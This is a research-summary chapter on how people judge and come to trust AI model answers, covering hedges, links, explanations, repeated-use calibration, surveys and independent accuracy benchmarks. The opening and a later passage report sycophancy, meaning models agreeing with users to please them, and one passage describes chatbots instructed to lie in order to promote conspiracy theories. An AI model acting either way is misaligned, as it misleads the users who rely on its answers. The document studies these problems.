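Developers can change what training rewards. OpenAI scored GPT-5's replies for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use and made that score part of the reward. In August 2025 it reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures don't measure whether GPT-5 also became less willing to accept valid corrections.

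Training examples can also help. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, trained models to judge claims as true or false, with a user's opinion attached to each claim at random. Because the opinions did not predict the right answers, the models learned to ignore them, and they also repeated users' opinions less often on new prompts. Ignoring an opinion makes sense when the user gives no reasons for it, but an assistant that ignored every opinion would also ignore users who knew more than it did.

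Users can avoid some of the problem by asking a neutral question before saying what they think. If the assistant later changes its answer, they can ask for the evidence behind the change and check it themselves. If the assistant changed its answer only because they disagreed, the new answer deserves no more trust than the old one.

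## How people judge answers they cannot check

People who ask an assistant about a drug or a point of law usually don't know enough to tell whether the answer is right. They can still see how long it is, how confident it sounds, how detailed it is and whether it has links. Researchers have measured how much these cues sway people and how well people use them to tell true answers from false ones.

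### How much the text gives away

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each participant judged 40 answers. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the model's answers with its ordinary explanations but not its own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance:

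| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple-choice exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia with short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but readers received very little of it. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

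People also overestimated the models' accuracy. This finding is weaker, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the full range of the models' confidence, including many on which it was low. The models answered only 50–63% of the questions correctly, so anyone who expected their usual accuracy would have been overconfident. The choice of questions probably also made the models' own confidence look more informative than it would on an ordinary mix.

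All three models are now old, but newer models' wrong answers still read much like their right ones. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Someone who judged the answers only by how certain they sounded would score 0.56, a little worse than Steyvers' participants.

### Length, fluency and tone

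In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a level of confidence. People were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in replies with no explanation. The data were 25 times more likely if long explanations raised confidence than if they made no difference.

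Long explanations didn't help people judge the answers. People's discrimination score was 0.54 with them and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that post-training makes the problem worse, because raters prefer long, detailed explanations and models learn to write them.

Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Users may still have noticed the errors, marking the eloquent chatbot down for its mistakes and up by the same amount for its style.

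A friendly, conversational style has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one prompt and got a false answer in a more or less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style also makes people more likely to believe true answers.

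People also usually find an answer more believable when it sounds confident, though not always. In a study at Aalborg University in Denmark, 24 people rated a chatbot's confident answers as more credible than its uncertain ones, but some became suspicious when it seemed too confident, especially if it couldn't back up its claims.

A longer discussion may not expose a false claim, even though the arguments for it should be worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. The truth had no consistent advantage. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who had talked to the misleading one reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

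In the same experiments, however, arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguing for it did, and a later correction undid the misleading chatbot's effect. The chatbots had instructions to mislead and permission to lie, so the result is better evidence of what readers can detect than of how assistants normally behave.

### When detail helps

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources. An explanation made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers.

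People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was none. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the evidence is limited. But the result makes sense, because readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject.

Detail is also useful to a reader who has something to compare it with. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones, on a board that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked them what they would do next. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 79% of its right moves and 78% of its wrong ones. When the AI added a precise description of the piece it had chosen,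 acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57% and acceptance of right moves didn't change.

The description worked because people knew which piece the AI was supposed to pick. Illingworth had the same advantage with the summary of his own paper.

### Links that few people open

A reader can doubt an answer without checking it, and may act on it anyway. A literature review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey, announced by Analysis Group (2026), separates three things that researchers often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking, verification is checking it against another source, and reliance is using it in a decision.

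Links make answers easier to check, and they seem to help people judge which ones to rely on. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw links relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on right answers more than links did, but they also increased reliance on wrong ones. Both links and explanations made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so even a useful link may discourage that kind of check.

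People also judge an answer by the source it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the publishers' association AOP. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90% trusted the answer. The figure was about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

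Publishers have an interest in showing that their names add value, and a correlation like this doesn't prove that the name causes readers to trust an answer. Trusting an answer because of the publisher's name is sensible only when the answer reports the source correctly. The EBU's reviewers found answers that linked to respected broadcasters whose pages the assistant hadn't used. A reader who goes by the name alone would trust those answers as if they came from the broadcaster.

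Most people don't expect to click the media links in an AI answer. In the same survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). People may well click less often than they say.

Experiments that record behaviour differ widely in how often they find people checking answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini. Participants who saw ordinary answers ran their own web search on about 34% of the questions. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, nearly half of the people given the option to check the health assistant's answer took it. But Kim, Vaughan and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI search in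 which participants rarely opened the links. How often people check probably depends a lot on how easy checking is and whether something on the screen reminds them to do it.

### What people do with a hedge

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants decided whether to rely on an answer after seeing only the phrase that introduced it:

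| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The phrases rank in the expected order, but the finer differences deserve little weight. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that about 25 people judged each phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be four people.

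It is harder to establish whether hedges lead to better decisions, and researchers disagree even about what one influential experiment found. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and others tested hedges in an AI search engine's answers. Villavicencio and colleagues write that the phrase in the title made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal version ("there is an uncertainty, but...") worked less well. Poelitz and colleagues write that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. These accounts could both be true only if people also rejected more of the right answers. In the 2025 study of explanations and links, Kim and others describe some expressions of uncertainty, though not all, as helping people rely on AI appropriately, which fits Villavicencio and colleagues' account better.

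The puzzle experiment shows why the results might vary. Poelitz and colleagues added hedges to the AI's messages in two ways. In one version they used the answer key, and put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they put a hedge wherever the model's own stated uncertainty was high. About 42 people saw each version:

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
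|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges placed using the answer key | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges placed using the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Ordinary message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

Hedges placed using the answer key worked nearly as well as letting people see the board. Hedges based on the model's uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves more than acceptance of wrong ones. Only 36% of the moves were right. If accepting a wrong move did as much harm as accepting a right one did good, people would have done slightly better with the description alone.

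This is a harsh test of a model's own hedges, though, because the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on the moves in this experiment. Its discrimination score was 0.50 on those moves, compared with 0.65 across all the recorded games. Hedges that better track whether an answer is right should help more, and Steyvers and colleagues found some evidence of this. They kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model gave a low probability. In those cases, people's confidence was a better guide to whether the answer was right.

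Hedging reduces people's reliance on an assistant's right answers as well as its wrong ones, unless the assistant hedges mostly on the wrong ones. A company that wants its assistant to express more doubt should first measure how well the assistant can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Scores, diagrams and highlighted words

An assistant can also show its uncertainty visually instead of putting it into words. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three displays with no display, using the same eight answers, half of them wrong. One display was a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another was a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and the third highlighted doubtful words in red.

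| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 67% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 65% |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was about the same for right answers (from 83% to 89%) as for wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Perhaps people took the absence of highlighting as a sign that the words were reliable. Some participants found the highlighting useful for deciding what to check.

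The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They ran a web search on 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people with no display, and were less likely to open the links in the answer. The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside help. But participants' accuracy didn't improve, so another possible explanation is that the diagram only looked thorough.

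These results don't show which format is best, because each display used a different estimate of uncertainty. The highlighting was based on the probabilities of individual words, which partly reflect how predictable the wording is, while the model stated the other scores itself. A poor result may be due to the estimate rather than the format. Separating the two would require testing the same estimate in several formats.

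Even a good warning might not raise accuracy in such experiments, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give people a better one. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants became better at judging its answers but didn't get more questions right themselves.

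Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to pick one of four options. Someone with a doubtful answer about a drug dose can ask a pharmacist, or do nothing until they know more. In the opening example of 100 answers, the flags helped only because people could avoid acting on the flagged answers. Experiments that force participants to choose therefore probably understate the value of a good warning. Forced choice doesn't fully explain the results on the medical questions, though, because those participants could search the web and still did no better with a display.

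### General warnings

Most assistants display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Early evidence suggested that such notices help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine and hallucinated text, with or without a warning. The warning lowered people's accuracy ratings of hallucinated text but did not change their ratings of genuine text. A general warning contains no information about any particular answer, so it can have this effect only by making people read more carefully. It should help most when a careful reader can spot the error.

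The health assistant experiment was less encouraging. Besides varying the chatbot's style, Liao and Sundar gave people one of four set-ups:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that people could click to check whether evidence supported the answer
- the same kind of button, which people had to click before going on

According to McVerry, the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Where clicking was optional, some of that difference may have arisen because people who already had doubts were more likely to click. Still, a button that checks the answer gives people information that an icon can't, because its result depends on whether the answer is true.

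A check like this is only as reliable as the evidence it finds. All the answers in Liao and Sundar's experiment were false, so any increase in scepticism was an improvement. A real button would also need to preserve people's trust in true answers, which the experiment couldn't test.

### Whether people take more care in real life

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Steyvers and colleagues paid theirs $5 or $8 however well they judged the answers, and told those in the trivia experiments not to look anything up. In the puzzle study, a misplaced piece had no lasting consequences. A person deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has far more reason to check, so laboratory results may exaggerate how easily people accept a false answer when it matters.

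The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Villavicencio and colleagues put a search box and links next to every question, which they acknowledge may have encouraged people to verify. Someone using an assistant on a phone has to leave the conversation to check an answer.

Website traffic gives some evidence of how people treat AI answers in ordinary use. Reeves reports that visits referred to premium UK publishers' sites fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025, and that an AI Overview made users 18% less likely to click through to a source. These figures are consistent with people accepting the answer on the page. They don't show how much harm that does, because many of the answers will have been right, and people may click more when the question is serious.

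Higher stakes should lead people to check answers more often, but checking helps little when they have only the text to go on. A worried patient who rereads an answer may notice a contradiction or a claim that conflicts with what their doctor said. If the answer is consistent, fluent and wrong, rereading won't reveal the error, and the patient would do better to open a source or call the doctor.

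## How users' trust changes with experience

People who can't judge a single answer may still learn, over months of use, how often an assistant is right. Engineers studied this kind of learning in pilots and factory operators long before chatbots existed. John Lee and Katrina See reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* (2004) and warned that people may rely on a machine that isn't good enough for the job because they trust it too much, or ignore a capable one because they trust it too little.

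Trust also affects what people learn about a system's performance. Lee and See point out that operators who distrust a machine tend not to use it, so they never see it work well enough to restore their trust. Too much trust in an assistant can be just as hard to correct, since people who stop checking its answers no longer find its mistakes.

Lee and See also thought trust should be specific. On their view, a pilot might trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land in a crosswind, and should reassess that trust after a software update. Users of an AI assistant would likewise need different levels of trust for its answers about history and its reading of charts.

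### How people react to a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to use MBA students' applications to predict how well they would do. Participants who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were were less likely to choose the model than those who hadn't, even though it made smaller errors than the human forecasters. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

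The participants didn't dislike algorithms in general, since most of those who hadn't seen the model at work chose it. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. Perhaps people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, so an error disappoints them more.

These participants saw every error, because the outcome eventually shows whether a forecast was right. A user may never learn that an assistant's answer was false, and so may never react to the error.

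### What a few confident errors do

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed each participant 60 answers from a simulated AI, along with its stated confidence in each answer. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. For each answer, participants decided whether it was right, bet up to 10¢ on their decision, and then learned whether they had won.

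The AI was normally right about 70% of the time. It stated 45–85% confidence when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong, so its confidence was a useful guide to whether it was right. One group saw only answers like these. For a second group, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong, and the AI stated 70–100% confidence in each. The remaining 45 answers were normal.

The second group bet about 5¢ on average, compared with 7¢ in the first, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. Instead of the five confident errors, a third group saw five right answers with very low confidence. Their bets fell less than the second group's, but afterwards they won only 4.2¢ per question, close to the second group's 4.0¢ and below the first group's 5.2¢.

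Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Answers judged correctly after question 40 | Total won from question 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single error had no clear effect. People who saw five errors eventually judged the answers almost as well as people who saw none, but they still bet 1.5¢ less.

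Participants bet on their own verdicts, so someone who was sure an answer was wrong could put 10¢ on that. The bets therefore don't quite measure trust in the AI, although the researchers treat them that way. A low bet shows doubt about whether the AI's stated confidence helps tell right answers from wrong ones. For an assistant that expresses doubt in its replies, trust in its stated confidence may be the kind that matters most.

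The caution cost people money, because a bet won or lost the same amount, so anyone who was right 90% of the time should have bet the full 10¢. It was understandable at question 15, when a third of the answers they had seen were confidently wrong and nobody had told them that the bad run was over. It is harder to justify by question 60, after 45 normal answers.

Confident errors in one subject also reduced trust in another. When the AI answered both trivia and mathematics questions but made confident errors in only one subject, participants' bets fell by 0.94¢ on that subject and by 0.53¢ on the other. Some loss of trust in the other subject makes sense, since the same system answers both. How much is reasonable depends on how closely the system's errors in one subject predict its errors in another, which participants had little chance to learn.

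The average session lasted 6.7 minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker in ordinary use, where hours or days pass between questions. Ordinary users also don't find out immediately whether each answer was true, so they may react to errors more slowly or never notice them.

### Winning trust back

Companies can restore trust without making their systems more reliable. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found in *The role of trust in automation reliance* that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust again, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation is more useful if it helps people predict the next error. For example, "I often miscount objects in photographs" gives users a reason to check the next count, while a bare apology after each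 mistake doesn't help them predict the next one.

In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Users of an assistant can change or ignore anything it writes, which may be one reason many keep using it after they have caught it making mistakes.

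### How many right answers it takes

Suppose a user checks n answers, picked at random, and finds no errors. If the assistant gets a share e of its answers wrong, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of e that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

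e ≈ 3/n

An assistant with a higher error rate than this would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all n checks. These are the exact values:

| Checked answers, all of them right | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten correct answers in a row therefore don't rule out an assistant that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. A user would need about 300 correct answers in a row to support the claim that the error rate is under 1%. Checking that many would take ten hours at two minutes each, the time Illingworth takes to check a figure.

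Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% will probably make at least one error in 300 answers, since it has only a 22% chance of getting them all right. After one error, the user needs about 475 checks in total to support the claim that the error rate is under 1%, and after two errors, about 630.

Users can learn that an assistant is unreliable much faster than they can learn that it is reliable. If an assistant's error rate were 1%, the chance of finding two or more errors in the first ten checks would be about 0.4%, so a user who found two could reject the 1% claim almost at once. It is therefore reasonable for users to lose trust faster than they gain it, and some of what looks like algorithm aversion is not a bias. The aversion of Dietvorst's participants was less justified, because the alternative was a human forecaster who made larger errors.

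Experience is more useful when the user can tolerate a higher error rate. In the opening example, relying on an answer made sense only if the chance of error was below about 9%. Checking 32 answers and finding no errors would be evidence that the chance was that low. The assistant in the example, with its 10% error rate, would have had only a 3% chance of getting all 32 right.

### Why real experience counts for less

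Few users check as many as 300 answers. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys people worldwide about their news habits for its annual Digital News Report. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports from the 2026 edition that only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Someone who asks ten questions a day and checks one in twenty would need 600 days to reach 300 checks.

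Most people probably check the answers that look doubtful or surprising, so the answers they check aren't a random sample. Checking those is a sensible use of their time, but it leaves out the confident, plausible errors they most need to know about.

Users also count the mistakes they miss as successes. If a user notices only a share d of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate becomes roughly 3/(nd). After 300 answers with no noticed errors, that bound is 2% if the user notices half of all errors, and 5% if the user notices one in five. People who never look anything up notice few errors outside the subjects they know, so a year of seemingly trouble-free use may be very weak evidence that the assistant is accurate.

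Users also can't infer much about an assistant's accuracy in one subject from its accuracy in another. A user who makes 300 checks without finding an error, spread evenly over ten subjects, has 30 in each, which supports an error rate of under 10% for any one of them. Pooling all 300 checks supports a lower rate, but only for future questions with the same mix of subjects. It doesn't cover someone who has always asked about recipes and now asks about a drug.

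When a company releases a new model, some of what users learned from the old one probably still applies, since successive models from one company often have similar strengths. But the 3/n calculation covers only the model that gave the answers, and the company may replace that model within the 600 days. A new version can also be worse in some way, as ChatGPT's users found when OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

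### Getting it right every time

Users may also take one right answer as proof that the assistant can handle that sort of question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether this is safe. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four, and the versions in each group differed only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of the picture.

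Each model answered every question six times. From these attempts the researchers estimated how often it would be right on 16 tries out of 16, with four tries at each of the four versions. These are the results for the top five models and two others:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
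| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on single tries, but they averaged only 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

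If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would answer correctly on all 16 tries only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

The clusters of errors are narrow, so users have difficulty learning from them. When one of the 12 best models made any errors on a group of four versions of a question, it usually made them all on one version and got the other three right on every attempt. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. There were 78 wrong attempts on that version and 11 on the other three combined. A user who had asked those three would have had good reason to trust the answer to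 the fourth.

People's sense of what is difficult doesn't help much either. Kelly and colleagues had people try the original questions without any tools, and found that models tended to do best on the kinds of question people did worst on, with a correlation of −0.64. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Some of the models' worst results were in counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Someone who has watched an assistant solve a hard logic problem may therefore trust it to count the objects in a picture, although its success at logic is weak evidence that it can count.

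Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these aren't error rates for everyday use. Misreading a picture caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the groups without pictures, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries 83–97% of the time. People got 91% of the original questions right, so the best models were more accurate than the average person on a single try. Nobody asked the people to answer 16 times, so their consistency is unknown.

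Most of the errors also came without a warning. An AI judge found that Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of the failures it examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge gave lower figures for all three.

The results show why evidence about one version of an assistant may not apply to another. Claude Fable 5.1 was right on all 16 tries in 50% of cases, and its successor, 5.2, in 74%. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92% to 74% when the researchers lowered its reasoning setting from the highest to a low one, so even a user who stays with the same model needs separate evidence for each setting.

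### What surveys show about use and trust

Surveys can't follow individual answers, but several record how use and trust have changed over the past few years. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024. The survey's own report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), notes that Pew changed the question in between. Pew used to ask only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

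Attitudes toward AI haven't improved as use has grown. In the same survey, which Pew carried out in February 2026, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. Adults under 30 were especially likely to use AI but were also more negative about it than older people. Expecting AI to harm society is different from doubting an assistant's answers, since someone can believe what ChatGPT writes about tax and still fear for their job. But among people who don't use chatbots, concern about accuracy was one of the most common major reasons, behind a lack of interest.

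In August 2025 and August 2026, Pew asked more directly about trust in the AI summaries that appear above search results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports how many people see them, and an Inland News Today article with the same title (2026) reprints Pew's findings on trust. The 2025 trust figures come from Pew's earlier report.

| US adults | 2025 | 2026 |
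|---|---|---|
| See AI summaries often or extremely often | 45% | 59% |
| Have at least some trust in them (of those who have seen them) | 53% | 58% |
| Trust them a lot (of those who have seen them) | 6% | 7% |

Trust did rise here, though by much less than exposure. Some people who had already seen the summaries probably came to trust them more, unless the change is partly sampling error. On Eddy's figures, the share of adults who had seen the summaries grew from about 74% to 83%. If nobody in the original group had changed their mind, nearly all of the newcomers would have had to trust the summaries to lift trust from 53% to 58%. Pew didn't test whether the summaries had become more accurate, so the survey can't show whether the extra trust was warranted.

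The summaries also show why use is a poor measure of trust. Google and Bing put them at the top of the page, so people can see more of them each year without choosing to. Other people use a chatbot because it is quick or because their employer expects it and, like Baier's shoppers, rely on it without trusting it.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a growing share of people who get news directly from chatbots. According to The Decoder, the share who do so weekly rose from 7% to 10% across the countries in the Digital News Report, but only 44% of these users trust the news they get this way.

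A rise in trust among an assistant's users doesn't prove that experience made anyone trust it more, because people who distrust it may have stopped using it. Suppose 60 of 100 users trust an assistant, and 20 of the other 40 stop using it. If nobody changes their mind, the share of users who trust it still rises from 60% to 75%.

The largest international comparison produced results similar to those of the American surveys. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, use had risen and trust had fallen. The survey questions were about AI systems in general, so part of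 the fall in trust may reflect worries about jobs or privacy.

In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reports that 57% of US adults who ever got news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Haner also reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and another 20% did so rarely.

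That 57% measures what people think they noticed, and Pew didn't check whether they were right. It would fall if chatbots made fewer mistakes, but also if people became worse at spotting them. Only 29% of people who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true, while 36% find it difficult and 34% aren't sure, according to Plainspoke (2026), a newsletter that summarised the survey.

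## Independent testing and legal responsibility for false answers

An organisation that tests assistants can check hundreds of answers, which few users will do. It also checks answers that seem correct, so it finds plausible errors that users miss.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

In October 2026 Full Fact published the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. For ten weeks its fact-checkers and data scientists had asked leading models the same questions every day. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries, while others covered contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team used five criteria:

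- Factuality: are the claims accurate, and do they fairly represent the evidence?
- Transparency: does the answer express uncertainty, credit good sources and separate fact from opinion?
- Timeliness: is the information current, and does the model recognise when it may not be?
- Consistency: does the model give the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
- Civic responsibility: is the answer balanced on questions that matter to democracy, and does it avoid spreading misinformation?

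Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or missed a change to a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which may be right for most people in the UK but mislead someone in Scotland. The models varied in how clearly they credited their sources. In a handful of cases they were plainly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

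Asking the same questions every day helps expose inconsistent answers. Ten weeks of daily testing produces about 70 answers to each question from each model. If a model gets a question wrong 5% of the time, at random, a user who asks once will probably not see the error, but someone who asks 70 times has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. Repetition also shows whether a model's answers stay correct when the right answer changes.

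But 70 answers to one question are evidence about only that question. If a model got all 22 questions right every time, the calculation for a user's own checks would give an upper bound of about 13% on its error rate for similar questions. That bound assumes a random sample of questions, but Full Fact chose these 22 itself. The set is also too small to rank models that perform about equally well. If one got 20 questions right and another 18, the difference could easily be due to chance.

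Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so anyone can dispute its marking, but developers can also correct those particular answers without improving the rest. Artificial Analysis avoids this by keeping the AA-Omniscience questions private, but this means outsiders cannot check its marking. A tester could publish some questions and hold back others. A much higher score on the published questions would suggest that developers had tuned their models to them.

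Other organisations test on a larger scale. The Open Data Institute's CitizenQuery-UK covers questions about public services, and ODI also reports high levels of inconsistency. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes using AI judges to mark thousands of answers about the news. The judges found at least one factual error in about 30% of the answers, and they agreed with an expert consensus 86% of the time. If they misjudged 14% of accurate answers and 14% of inaccurate ones, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 22%. Marking by hand avoids this problem but limits how many questions a charity can cover.

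### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Developers can test their own models on far more questions than a charity can, but they also decide which results to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model on 3 September 2026, included a hallucination rate from the company's internal test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the post to trace how that rate changed:

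| Time (US Eastern) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2.23 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5.20 pm | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Not all the revisions to the post favoured OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's models gained a point or two on a health test.

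A variation of a few percentage points matters little for a score of 83%, but it can double or halve a rate of 4%. It also changes the apparent improvement, since Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's on the first set of figures and 79% lower on the second.

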